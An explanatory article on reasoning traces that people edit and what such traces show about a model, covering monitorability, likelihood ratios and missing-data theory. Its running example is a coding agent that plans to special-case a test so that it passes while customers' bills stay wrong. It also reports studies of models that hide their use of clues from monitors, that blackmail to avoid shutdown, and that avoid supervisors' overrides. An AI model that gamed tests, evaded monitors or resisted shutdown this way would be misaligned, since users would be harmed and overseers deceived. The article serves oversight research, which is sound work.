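# Reasoning traces written jointly by a human and a model: who their author is and what they are evidence of

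## Reasoning traces and the ways people write in them

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a language model writes as intermediate steps before it gives its answer. Traces range from a few sentences to tens of thousands of words, and models that write them solve many problems they would otherwise get wrong. Developers and safety researchers read traces because a trace can reveal that a model is cheating on a test, has misunderstood its instructions, or is planning something its users would not want.

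Some systems also let people edit the trace. A user can delete a mistaken step or replace it with a better one, and the model continues from the altered text. The finished trace then has more than one author, so a reader can no longer treat every line as evidence of what the model was doing. How much a reader can still learn about the model from the trace depends on how models produce text and on how informative an unedited trace is.

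### How a trace grows, and what an edit does to it

A language model works in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. If q is the question and x₁, x₂, … are the tokens of the trace, the model computes p(xₜ | q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of token t given everything before it. The probability of the whole trace is the product of these terms.

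A reasoning model writes each step once, and that step is then part of the input for everything it writes afterward. Quanta Magazine's essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes these models as generating prompts and feeding them back to themselves. Writing out steps can help the model calculate. It produces each token in a single run through the network (a forward pass), which allows only a limited number of consecutive stages of calculation. When a problem needs more stages, the model can write down an intermediate result and start the next pass from there.

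For example, a coding agent (a model that can read and change files and run programs) has to fix a failing test in billing software. In step 1 of its trace, it writes that there is a rounding error. In step 2, it proposes adding code that recognises the test's invoice and returns the total the test expects. The test would pass, but real customers would still get wrong bills. A person reading along replaces step 2 with "I should repair the rounding function", and the model continues from there.

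To make that change, the software deletes step 2 and everything the model wrote after it, since that later text followed from the old step. It then inserts the person's sentence in place of step 2, inside the model's own turn. Engineers call text in that position a prefill. The model computes the next token from the question, step 1 and the new sentence. Unless the software adds a note, nothing in that input marks the sentence as someone else's or shows that step 2 used to read differently, and the model has no separate memory of the exchange to check it against. In the notation above, step 1 is still a draw from the model given q. The new step 3 is a draw from the model given q, step 1 and the human sentence, which is not itself a draw from the model.

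Much of an edit's effect comes from discarding the text that follows it. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes an experiment that kept this later text. Agents handling log files, some of them locked, wrote out a plan before acting. The researchers then changed a statement about a file's state in the finished trace and left the rest alone. The edit shifted the models' internal scores towards the new value but changed the agent's command in only one pair of cases. One edited trace listed a file as unlocked but still concluded that the agent should not touch it, and the agent followed that conclusion. Similarly, if someone rewrote step 2 of the billing trace but left in a later line reading "now add the special case", the model would quite likely still add it.

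### Five kinds of entry

Replacing step 2 is a rewrite. A rewrite can keep the meaning, as in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026), where the researchers had a second model paraphrase the first half of a trace and gave the paraphrase to the model under test as a prefill. A rewrite can also replace the whole trace. In one condition of *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026), a model was shown the correct translation and reasoned its way towards it, and the researchers substituted that trace for the original.

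An insertion adds a step without changing the ones before it. For example, the person might insert "Other parts of the program call this function too" after step 1 of the billing trace. The old step 2 is discarded because it comes after the insertion, and the model has to decide again what to propose. Inserted steps can be useful or irrelevant; the study of whether models detect changes used irrelevant ones.

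If the person deletes step 2 and does nothing else, the model is only sampling again from exactly the input it had the first time, and it may well write the same proposal. The translation researchers dealt with this by adding an explanation. They kept the text before the faulty span, told the model that a problematic step had been removed there, described the problem, and asked it to reconsider the source from that point on.

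That explanation is appended guidance, the fourth kind of entry. People can also use appended guidance alone, leaving the existing steps as they are and adding a remark at the end, such as "Remember that real invoices go through this code". Inside the trace, the remark looks like one of the model's own thoughts, but the model can recognise it as someone else's if it is in the user's turn, where the translation researchers put theirs.

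The last way to shape a trace is to choose among continuations the model writes. The software generates several from the same point, and a person, or a ranking program acting for the person, keeps one. The model writes every word of the finished trace, but the person still influences it, and that influence is greater the less often the model would have taken the chosen direction on its own.

### What the model would have written anyway

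Researchers measure this by resampling: generating the rest of a trace many times from a chosen point and counting the outcomes. *VERS* (2026), a study of methods for steering reasoning models, uses a similar technique. The researchers took 200 correct traces and had the model write 60 more tokens from two points in each, one before an ordinary paragraph and one right before a paragraph in which the original trace expressed doubt with the word "Wait". The next paragraph opened with doubt 8.8% of the time from the ordinary points and 96.5% of the time from the points before "Wait".

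Those two shares show that how much a reader learns from a "Wait" depends on where it appears in the trace. Where the preceding text had made doubt almost certain, the word added little information, whereas at an ordinary point it would have been a surprise. The shares also show how much a person can shape a trace just by choosing among continuations. Suppose that doubt has an 8.8% chance of coming next. A person who looks through 25 independent continuations has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that expresses doubt, and can keep that one. The resulting trace is in the model's own words, but it shows caution at a point where the model is usually not cautious.

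In machine learning, a policy is the rule that selects the next action, which here is the next token. Text is on-policy at a given point if the model wrote it there or plausibly could have, and off-policy otherwise. This is separate from who typed the words. A person can type a sentence that the model was about to produce anyway, and a sentence that a model wrote for one problem is off-policy when someone pastes it into another.

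The exact wording makes a poor test because almost any particular sentence is improbable, including the model's own. A better test is to resample from the end of step 1 and count the continuations that propose the same thing in any words. If 40 out of 100 propose repairing the rounding function, the person has steered the agent toward a proposal it often makes. If none do, the true rate might still be as high as 3% or so, but the agent is now continuing from a proposal it would seldom have made alone. There is no sharp cutoff between these two cases.

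### Where people can edit a trace

The practice predates the present generation of reasoning models. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted a Google language model to alternate written thoughts with actions such as searching Wikipedia or moving about a simulated house. A thought has no effect on the outside world and only joins the context from which the model produces later thoughts and actions. They pointed out that a person could therefore correct the agent mid-task "by thought editing". But editing a thought does not undo the effects of actions already taken. If the billing agent has already saved the special case to a file, rewriting step 2 does not remove it.

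Human writing shaped ReAct's thoughts even before anyone edited them. The prompts contained one to six worked examples, in which annotators wrote down their own thoughts alongside their actions. The thoughts also improved performance in the simulated house, where the best trial with thoughts succeeded on 71% of tasks and the best trial without them on 45%.

Later tools made editing an ordinary feature. Yoo (2025), in *Co-CoT*, describes a system in which the model numbers its steps and, before answering, asks the user whether to change any of them. The user can ask it to replace step 2 or remove step 1, for example, and the model then redoes the steps that depend on the change. (Yoo also mentions an earlier system, iToT, with a visual interface for correcting and extending a model's thoughts.) The paper presents a design and one worked dialogue but no measurements, so it does not show how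 well the method works. Because the editing takes place in conversation, the old step and the user's request both stay in the text the model reads, whereas a prefill includes neither. The model therefore has the information to tell that a person intervened, and only its instructions are meant to keep it from using the old step.

In Yoo's design, the system also logs each original step with the user's revision and uses the log to steer future completions towards that user's habits. Over time, the user would influence even steps they never edited, which makes it harder to say later who wrote what.

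Outsiders mostly cannot edit the raw traces of the leading commercial models because they cannot see them. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI has kept its models' raw traces from the public since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. A model's developers can edit its traces freely, as can anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights, because editing only requires control over the text that the model reads.

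### What an unedited trace is evidence of

A trace that nobody has interfered with is at least a sample of what the model writes. If the billing agent writes a plan to special-case the test in such a trace, then this model sometimes writes such plans when given this task. Overseers usually want to conclude more than that, and their conclusions depend on one of two properties that are easy to confuse.

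Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what actually produced the answer. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines the monitorability of a whole system as the degree to which people can tell what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The monitorability of the trace alone is the degree to which a reader can use it to predict or detect properties of the model's behaviour. A trace can be faithful without being monitorable, or monitorable without being faithful. For example, a model might record its reasoning exactly in a shorthand that no monitor can read, or give a false account that still reveals what it is doing.

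The second possibility is more common in practice, and the evaluation organisation METR gives a toy example of it. A model cannot solve a hard problem, but its prompt contains a clue stating that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. In its trace, the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then wonders what 16 plus 7 makes, and answers 23. The model made up the dream, but the trace shows all the arithmetic, and a reader can see that the number did not come from the problem. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* therefore proposes treating a trace less as a narrative about the model's reasoning and more as a tool, a scratchpad for work that the model cannot do in one go. A narrative fails if it leaves something out, whereas a tool should be judged by whether the model needed it for the job that the overseer cares about, because a model that needs the scratchpad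 has to write something on it.

Anthropic gave models questions that they got wrong, together with a simple clue to the answer (a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, for example), and counted how often the models admitted in their traces to using it. METR later replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems whose answers a model could not guess, and wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, some of which a model could decipher only by working them out in writing. In 21,272 runs with these harder clues, METR found three in which a model plausibly hid both its working and its use of the clue. A second model, which read only the problem, the trace and the output, flagged 99.3% of the runs in which the first model used the clue and 3.8% of those in which it did not, so a flag was about 26 times as likely when the clue had been used.

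This is the best case for reading traces, but METR used a relaxed standard, under which a trace passed if it either showed every major step or mentioned the clue. Under the strict standard, which required the trace to acknowledge the clue, the models were unreliable even with difficult clues. To get enough usable runs, METR also had to write what it calls a rather unnatural prompt, which pushed the models to use clues they would otherwise have ignored. Other work also supports reading traces. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read traces do better than monitors given only actions, and that longer traces are usually easier to monitor. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), recommended investing in the method but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may not last.

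One argument against relying on traces as evidence is that they can leave out things that influenced the model. A model can take in a simple clue within a single forward pass, and METR found that traces often omitted such clues. They could also omit any other influence that is equally easy to absorb, such as a hint about what the user would like to hear.

Quanta Magazine describes several other experiments that cast doubt on the text that does appear. In 2025 a team from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that between 30% and 60% of the steps in the traces of leading open models had "minimal causal impact" on the answers to benchmark mathematics questions. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones and saw no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New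 York University showed in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of a readable trace. Kambhampati compares the intermediate text to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the particular words hardly matter.

Researchers disagree about how widely these results apply. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that a well-known set of negative findings from Apple came from a quirk in models that are now obsolete. The critics accept that results on smaller open models may not carry over to the newest systems. The two bodies of evidence also conflict less than they seem to, because a model may pad an easy problem with unnecessary steps and still depend on its written steps for a hard one. A written step can also be useful to a monitor without affecting what the model does. For example, step 2 is a good warning even if the agent would have special-cased the test without writing it.

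Editing requires more of a trace than observation does, because a person who rewrites step 2 to change what the agent does is relying on that step, or its replacement, to have an effect. A trace that works very well for observation could therefore work poorly for intervention, and a monitor's success rate on unedited traces is little guide to how much an edit will achieve.

### Models that need the scratchpad less

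Overseers can rely on METR's argument only where a task is too hard for the model to do without writing. The range of such tasks has shrunk during 2026. Researchers measure this range by preventing models from writing out their steps. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for instance, used prompts and output restrictions to stop 14 models from reasoning in text before they answered questions from 43 benchmarks, and expressed each question's difficulty as the time a person would need to answer it.

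In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concluded that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working, while the best previously tested model had managed about 6 minutes. These are estimates of difficulty, and a separate attempt on a broader set of tasks, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, put the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same forecasters, using data up to April 2026, had expected models to pass 7 minutes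 by 2028.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) studies two stand-ins for monitorability: how much a model can do without a trace, and how well it can control what its trace contains. Models can do more without a trace as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and some architecture changes have the same effect. This is awkward because developers are trying to improve prediction anyway. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence for the link between better prediction and doing more without a trace. It also cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times and so fits more sequential computation into each token.

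Certain kinds of training can increase the second stand-in, control over the trace. In an earlier study, OpenAI found it reassuring that models were bad at controlling their traces. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's tests, recent models were better at leaving out specified content when explicitly told to, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often anything similar happens in ordinary use. OpenAI says that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests that ask the model to evade monitoring, and attributes this to both causes.

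Traces can still be useful, because many of the jobs people give to agents would take a person far longer than 40 minutes. But small decisions within those jobs may not appear in the trace. A programmer could repair a rounding function in a few minutes. If ability at competition mathematics carries over to code, which these figures do not establish, a model of Astra's strength could decide on the special case and type it in without ever writing a step 2, leaving the person reading along with nothing to edit.

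### Three readings of the edited billing trace

In the example, the agent wrote down its plan, and the person replaced it. Suppose the agent then opens the rounding function, corrects it and runs the test, which passes. A reviewer who sees only the finished trace will read that the agent noticed a rounding error, decided to fix it and did so.

The reviewer might read the trace as a record of the model's reasoning, as people read unedited traces. That reading is reasonable for step 1, false for step 2, and uncertain from step 3 onwards, because the model wrote those later steps from a starting point it may not have been likely to reach. Resampling from the end of step 1 would help show how likely that was. If the model went for the special case in most continuations, the finished trace would make it look better than it is.

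The trace might instead show the effect of a prompt. On this view, the person gave an instruction that happened to be in the model's turn, and the later steps show how well the agent repairs a rounding function when told to. They would give almost no evidence of what the agent will do with the next failing test if nobody intervenes.

Or the trace might be a joint plan, in which the person made a decision and the model supplied the means of carrying it out. A plan need not report anyone's past thinking, so it should be judged by whether the agent adopted the person's step as its own and kept to it, for instance by repairing the function properly when a quicker fix would also have made the test pass.

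## What an edited trace says about the model that helped write it

A reviewer who reads the billing trace as a record usually wants to learn something about the model, such as whether it tends to cheat on tests. A step is evidence of that tendency if an agent with it would write the step more often than an agent without it. The strength of the evidence is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the step's probability for the cheating agent divided by its probability for the honest one. The reviewer then multiplies their earlier odds that the agent tends to cheat by this ratio.

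The step can count as evidence even if it is unfaithful. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that models trained on partly scrambled traces of grade-school mathematics kept nearly all their accuracy, although none of the traces they wrote passed a validity check. Such a trace can still be a symptom, just as a cough is a symptom of an infection without describing it.

### The probability of a trace with two authors

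Take every step in the order in which it appeared, including steps that someone later deleted. When the model writes step sᵢ, it does so with probability p(sᵢ | cᵢ, H), where cᵢ is the text in front of it at that point (the question included) and H is the hypothesis that it tends to cheat. When a person makes an edit aⱼ, they do so with probability e(aⱼ | cⱼ). This covers their decision to step in, their choice of what to delete and the words they type. Leaving a step alone is a decision too, and gets a factor of its own. The probability of the whole record is the product of all these terms:

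P(record | H) = ∏ p(sᵢ | cᵢ, H) × ∏ e(aⱼ | cⱼ)

If the model does not tend to cheat, its own factors change but the person's stay the same, because H does not appear in them. In the likelihood ratio, the human factors therefore cancel. For the billing trace, with h for the sentence that the person put in place of s₂, this leaves:

LR = [p(s₁ | q, H) / p(s₁ | q, not H)] × [p(s₂ | q, s₁, H) / p(s₂ | q, s₁, not H)] × [p(s₃ | q, s₁, h, H) / p(s₃ | q, s₁, h, not H)] × …

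For this to work, the reviewer doesn't need to know the person's habits. The person may be fussy or lazy, or may rewrite every step that mentions invoices. But given the same trace, they must be equally likely to make the same edit whether or not the model tends to cheat. The reviewer must also have the text the person was reacting to, in this case the original step 2.

The human sentence h has no ratio of its own, so it is not direct evidence about the model, even if the model was about to write the same thing. A reviewer could find out whether it was by resampling from the end of step 1, but not by reading what the person typed.

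The sentence does appear to the right of the bar in every later factor. Step 3 is evidence of what the model does after the words "I should repair the rounding function", and its weight depends on how differently the two kinds of agent would behave at that point. Suppose that 95% of cheating agents and 98% of honest ones would go on to repair the function. A proper repair then tells the reviewer almost nothing. If the agent drifts back to the special case instead, and cheating agents do that 4% of the time and honest ones 0.2%, the ratio is 20. (These percentages are invented, as are the other figures for the billing agent below.)

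Models return to ideas that someone has removed from their traces. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave four openly available models the role of an office assistant that faces shutdown and could blackmail an executive. They removed sentences from traces that ended in blackmail, let the model continue, and counted how many removals it took before the idea stopped returning. Statements about the model's own survival were gone after roughly one to four removals, while important planning statements were harder to get rid of.

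A return to the old idea can also reveal a preference. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models trivial questions, such as whether they preferred indie or blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model answered consistently. They then planted text arguing for one of the options. All eight models were more likely to abandon the planted position when it opposed their usual choice, with odds 6.5 to 32.4 times as high as when it agreed. This makes it plausible that agents with different inclinations respond differently to the same inserted sentence, although taste in games is a different matter from cheating on tests.

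A reviewer should be slower to draw conclusions when the model goes along with an insertion. Macar and colleagues also took the opening parts of traces that a model had written after seeing a misleading hint, and pasted them into the same questions without the hint. The more they pasted, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) likewise reports that planted hints cut the share of answers containing an expected item by 73 to 92 percentage points, from over 99%. Someone who read only the later steps could easily mistake such answers for the model's usual ones.

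### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, explains the underlying distinction with wet grass. Someone who sees that the grass is wet has reason to think it rained, but someone who wets it themselves learns nothing about the weather. Ordinary probability notation can express only the first case, P(Rain | Wet), so Pearl adds an operator for actions and writes the second as P(Rain | do(Wet)), which equals P(Rain). He describes an intervention as surgery that cuts the tie between a thing and its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism unchanged.

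Wet grass is evidence of rain unless someone wet it with a hose, and similarly a step in the trace is evidence of what led the model to write it only if a person didn't insert it. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives a general rule for such interventions, called truncated factorisation. We first write the joint probability as the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. For each variable that someone sets from outside, we then remove its factor and put the new value into the remaining factors. The same rule covers several interventions in sequence, so it applies to a trace that a person has edited in ten places.

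At DeepMind, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, worked out what happens when a reasoner confuses the two. Let θ be something hidden, a an action and o what follows it. The updated belief about θ is proportional to one of these products:

- if a is something the reasoner observed: P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- if a came from outside: P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ), which measures how probable the action is under each possible value of the hidden variable θ. In Ortega and colleagues' example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which opens the one with the prize. Anyone who watches the expert open box 1 can infer that the prize is there. Suppose a program imitates the expert without information about where the prize is, and picks box 1 at random. If it treats its choice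 as though the expert had made it, it assigns a probability of 100% to finding the prize, when the chance is only 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion. A reviewer who attributes the person's sentence in the billing trace to the model makes the same kind of mistake, because they explain the sentence by a disposition that had no part in producing it.

Whether a person's edits are evidence about a model depends on whether they helped shape it. Ortega and colleagues point out that if opening a box determined where the prize was, choosing a box would be enough to know the prize's location. Similarly, when a developer trains a model on edited traces, the edits help form the next version's habits, so a reviewer of that version has good reason to study them. The edits still aren't evidence about the version that was running when the person made them.

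### The billing trace under four readings

Suppose that, before reading the trace, the reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent tends to cheat (odds of 1 to 19). An agent with the tendency proposes the special case in step 2 with probability 0.30, and an agent without it with probability 0.02. For simplicity, assume that step 1 and everything from step 3 onwards are equally likely whether or not the agent has the tendency.

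With a full edit log, the reviewer can read the original step 2. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.02 = 15, the odds become 15 to 19, and the probability that the agent tends to cheat rises to about 44%.

If nothing marks the edit, the reviewer finds a proposal to repair the rounding function and assumes that the model wrote it. Suppose a cheating agent would propose the repair half the time and an honest one nine times in ten. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5 / 0.9, and the probability that the agent is cheating falls to about 3%. The reviewer now trusts the agent more than before, even though it planned to cheat.

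A mark on the edited step prevents that mistake by showing that a person wrote the sentence. If the software has not kept the text it replaced, the reviewer might ignore the sentence and leave the probability at 5%. That wastes some information, because people do not choose steps to edit at random. Suppose people edit 90% of cheating proposals and 10% of all others. The chance of an edit at step 2 is then 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.34 for a cheating agent and 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.116 for an honest one. The ratio is about 2.9, which raises the probability to about 13%.

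| What the reviewer uses | Probability if the agent tends to cheat | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Updated probability that it tends to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original step 2, from the edit log | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 44% |
| The human sentence, mistaken for the model's | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 3% |
| Nothing from step 2, since a person wrote it | – | – | 1 | 5% |
| The fact that someone edited step 2 | 0.34 | 0.116 | 2.9 | 13% |

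The 13% is an average of two cases, weighted by how likely each is. Given the mark alone, there is a 24% chance that the missing text was a cheating proposal and a 76% chance that it was something else. Seeing the text would justify a 44% belief that the agent has the tendency in the first case and a 3.6% belief in the second. A reviewer who calculates the average correctly is not biased by the loss of the text, but can no longer tell the two cases apart. If their rule is to withdraw any agent with more than a 25% chance of having the tendency, they will leave this one running even if the missing text was a cheating proposal.

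A reviewer learns little from a step 2 that contains no cheating, as the 3.6% shows, because even an agent with the tendency leaves it out 70% of the time in this example. Real models also leave things out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a study of open-weight reasoning models, found that in 11.8% of cases where a misleading hint had influenced the model, the model did not acknowledge the hint in either its trace or its answer.

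### Deletions as missing data

Statisticians have long dealt with the same problem in surveys and medical trials, where people skip questions or drop out. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) gives two conditions under which an analyst using likelihoods or Bayes' rule can ignore the process that made data go missing. The data must be missing at random, and the parameters of that process must be "distinct" from those the analyst wants to learn about.

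Data can be "missing at random" even when the gaps follow a strict pattern, so the name is misleading. Rubin's definition requires that, given the data the analyst has, the probability of the gaps that occurred be "the same for all possible values of the missing data". Dropping out of a trial because of a high blood pressure reading at the last visit meets this condition if the analyst has that reading, but dropping out because of how one felt the next morning, which nobody wrote down, may not.

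*What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) sets out the proof, which uses the same cancellation that applies to the trace with two authors. When the data are missing at random, the probability of the gaps comes out of the likelihood as a separate factor. If the analyst's beliefs about the process that produced the gaps are also independent of their beliefs about the quantity of interest, that factor doesn't affect their conclusions about the quantity.

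An edit to the billing trace can create both kinds of gap. Suppose the person steps in as soon as step 2 appears, before the model can act on its proposal. The trace then doesn't show what the model would have done next. It might have typed in the special case, or noticed that real customers would get wrong bills and changed course. But the person interrupted because of step 2, so if the log contains step 2, the unwritten continuation is missing at random. The reviewer's evidence is sound, though there is less of it than there could have been. They can make up for the loss only if the software lets the original branch continue in a copy.

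If step 2 is missing from the log, its absence is evidence that it proposed cheating, because people delete cheating proposals nine times as often as other steps. Editing tools can easily create such gaps. *Co-FactChecker* (2026), a framework in which experts and a reasoning model check factual claims together, defines a trace edit as an operation that may delete or overwrite text the model has already committed to. The edited trace then replaces the old one, and the model continues reasoning from it. This is sensible for getting a better verdict on the claim, but anyone who wants to study the model needs the old text to be saved elsewhere before the edit takes effect.

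A mark showing that a step was edited, without the deleted text, is only as informative as the editor is selective. If people edited a tenth of all steps regardless of content, the mark would be uninformative and the reviewer's estimate would stay at 5%. If people edited every cheating proposal and nothing else, the mark would be as informative as the deleted text, and the estimate would rise to 44%. A reviewer without the text therefore needs to know roughly how often people edit each kind of step, but a reviewer with a full log does not.

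Unmarked deletions are worse. If the editing rates stay the same and every replacement proposes the repair, a finished trace proposes the repair in step 2 with probability 0.79 for an agent that tends to cheat and 0.926 for one that does not. After reading such a trace, a reviewer who knows that people edit this agent's traces, but not which ones, should put the probability that the agent tends to cheat at about 4%, barely below where they started. Clean traces from such a system are therefore almost no evidence about the agent. A cheating proposal that the editor misses keeps its full likelihood ratio of 15, as long as people never write such proposals themselves, because the editor misses one in ten from either kind of agent.

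Rubin's conditions protect a reviewer who weighs likelihoods, but not one who counts how many finished traces contain a cheating step and puts a margin of error around the result. Seaman and colleagues show that for methods that rely on how a statistic would vary over repeated samples, the simple guarantee requires that deletions not depend on any of the text, whether kept or deleted. Editors who look for bad steps choose deletions based on the text, so they break this condition and make cheating look rarer than it is across a whole collection of traces.

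Seaman and colleagues also describe a dispute between the statisticians Daniel Heitjan and Peter Diggle that bears on complete logs. Heitjan said that a data set with no gaps counted as missing at random, and Diggle objected that values could have gone missing for reasons connected with the values themselves. Heitjan's definition concerned only the data in hand, while Diggle's covered every data set that might have arisen. Heitjan's definition is enough for a reviewer judging the agent from one fully logged trace, however selectively the person edited.

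### Editors who know the model

Rubin's other condition, distinctness, fails when the editor has outside knowledge of the model. Suppose the editor has worked with the billing agent for weeks and has caught it special-casing tests before. When step 1 appears, they insert "I must not write code for this one test", though the agent has not proposed anything yet and nothing in step 1 called for the warning. If people insert such a warning 40% of the time with an agent that tends to cheat and 10% of the time with one that does not, the insertion has a likelihood ratio of 4. The insertion alone then raises a reviewer's probability that the agent tends to cheat from 5% to about 17%.

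The person is now like the expert who knows which box holds the prize. Their action carries information because the hidden fact helped cause it. The inserted sentence is closer to testimony from a colleague, though, and still isn't the model's reasoning. The reviewer should ask how much the person has seen of this agent and how often they have been wrong.

A reviewer who treats an insertion as the editor's testimony can also count the same evidence twice. If the reviewer has read the earlier traces that made the editor suspicious, the reviewer's prior already reflects them, and the insertion adds little. The reviewer can tell whether this has happened only if the log records the editor's reason as well as the edit.

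Other outside knowledge does no harm, because it would lead to the same edit with either kind of agent. For example, the person may know a great deal about the billing software, including that other programs call the rounding function, and may edit accordingly. A team that doesn't want its edits to carry information about the model could have people edit without telling them which model they are working with. That is feasible in a study, but much less so for someone who uses the same agent every day.

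### Edits that follow a monitor's flag

In many systems, people will look at a trace only because a monitor has flagged it, so the steps they edit are the ones that already looked bad. This selection does not spoil the evidence if the reviewer has a full log and the monitor reads only the trace, because the monitor then computes its flag from text that the reviewer also has. Given that text, the flag and the edit it leads to are equally likely for both kinds of agent, so neither affects the comparison between the two.

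The reviewer can still go wrong by treating the edit as confirmation. The monitor flags step 2, the person rewrites it because of the flag, and the reviewer sees both a suspicious step and an edit by a colleague who seems to have agreed. Multiplying the step's ratio of 15 by the edit's ratio of 2.9 would give a probability of about 70%. The correct figure is 44%, because the edit adds no evidence beyond what is already in step 2.

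When the original text of a step is gone, a mark showing that someone edited the step because a monitor flagged it provides exactly as much evidence as the flag. Suppose a monitor caught cheating proposals as reliably as METR's monitor caught the use of difficult clues (99.3%, with 3.8% false alarms), and people edited every step it flagged. The mark alone would then raise the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the model proposed cheating to about 23%. There is no reason to expect the same rates for billing code, but the example shows how much evidence a mark could preserve if edits were better targeted.

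The cancellation fails if the monitor has access to something the reviewer lacks, such as the network's internal activity. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* suggests that monitors may need this access to catch influences that models never put into words. Such a monitor could flag a harmless-looking step because of activity inside the network, and a person might then rewrite it. Two agents could have written the same visible text but differed in how likely they were to trigger the edit. The edit is therefore informative even to a reviewer who has the complete trace, but the reviewer needs the monitor's score and a list of its inputs to use it.

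If the monitor also scores the trace after the person has rewritten step 2, that later score reflects the person's sentence. Storing only the later score would build the mistake of the reviewer who ended up at 3% into the record of every trace.

### A model that expects edits

All these calculations assume that the model's own probabilities are fixed. The 0.30 probability that a cheating agent openly proposes the special case would most likely be estimated from traces that nobody edited, but a model that expects people to read and rewrite its steps might write different ones. Suppose that a cheating agent then makes the proposal openly only 5% of the time, while an honest agent still does so 2% of the time. The likelihood ratio drops from 15 to 2.5, and even a reviewer who finds the proposal in a complete log can put the probability of cheating at only about 12%. A reviewer who used the old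 figures would overestimate that probability, even though the log is accurate.

Whether training produces such a model depends on the method. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) proves that some standard learning objectives yield agents that ignore a supervisor's overrides, while others reward agents for avoiding them, for example by hiding from oversight. Those agents chose actions in simple formal environments, and training a language model is much messier. Still, a developer who rewards a model for the final result on tasks where people edit its traces gives it an incentive to adapt to those edits.

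Recognising a particular edit would also change the model's later steps. If the model takes the human sentence as a sign that someone is watching, a careful repair in step 3 may be a response to being watched, and the reviewer would need the probability of step 3 for an agent that believes it is being watched. When Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether someone had planted part of its earlier output, it correctly said so for 9% to 35% of insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on where the text was, and it never reported an insertion when there was none. The four open models in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* did only slightly better than guessing when warned that their traces might have been changed, and no better than guessing without the warning.

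Those results are about edits already in the text. To test whether expecting edits makes a model more guarded from the start, researchers could tell an agent that people rewrite its steps and compare how often it proposes special cases with and without that notice.

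## The edited trace as a prompt

The person editing the billing trace typed "I should repair the rounding function" as if it were the model's thought, but it may have worked as an instruction, like a line in the user's message. If it did, changing the text of a trace should change what the model does, and a sentence should have much the same effect in the trace as in the user's message.

### Mistakes and altered figures

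The usual test of the first point predates today's reasoning models. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues took traces that a language model had written for multiple-choice questions, about four sentences long on average. They had a second model rewrite one sentence to contain a mistake, discarded everything after it, let the first model continue and asked for its answer. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The second model changed 24% to 20%. The first model used the wrong figure and got 6%, which was not among the options, so it chose 4.67%. The correct answer was 7.2%.

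How often this happened depended on the task. Averaged over the possible positions of the mistake, the answer changed roughly half the time for algebra problems but only about 7% of the time for easy science questions. The model got 96% of the easy science questions right with or without a trace, so it hardly needed one. In algebra, writing a trace raised its accuracy from 28% to 43%. Some of the algebra answers would probably have changed even without the mistake, because the model rewrote the rest of the trace and its answers to hard questions vary between attempts. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, still recommends this kind of test, because changing a step that a model depends on should change the output in a predictable way.

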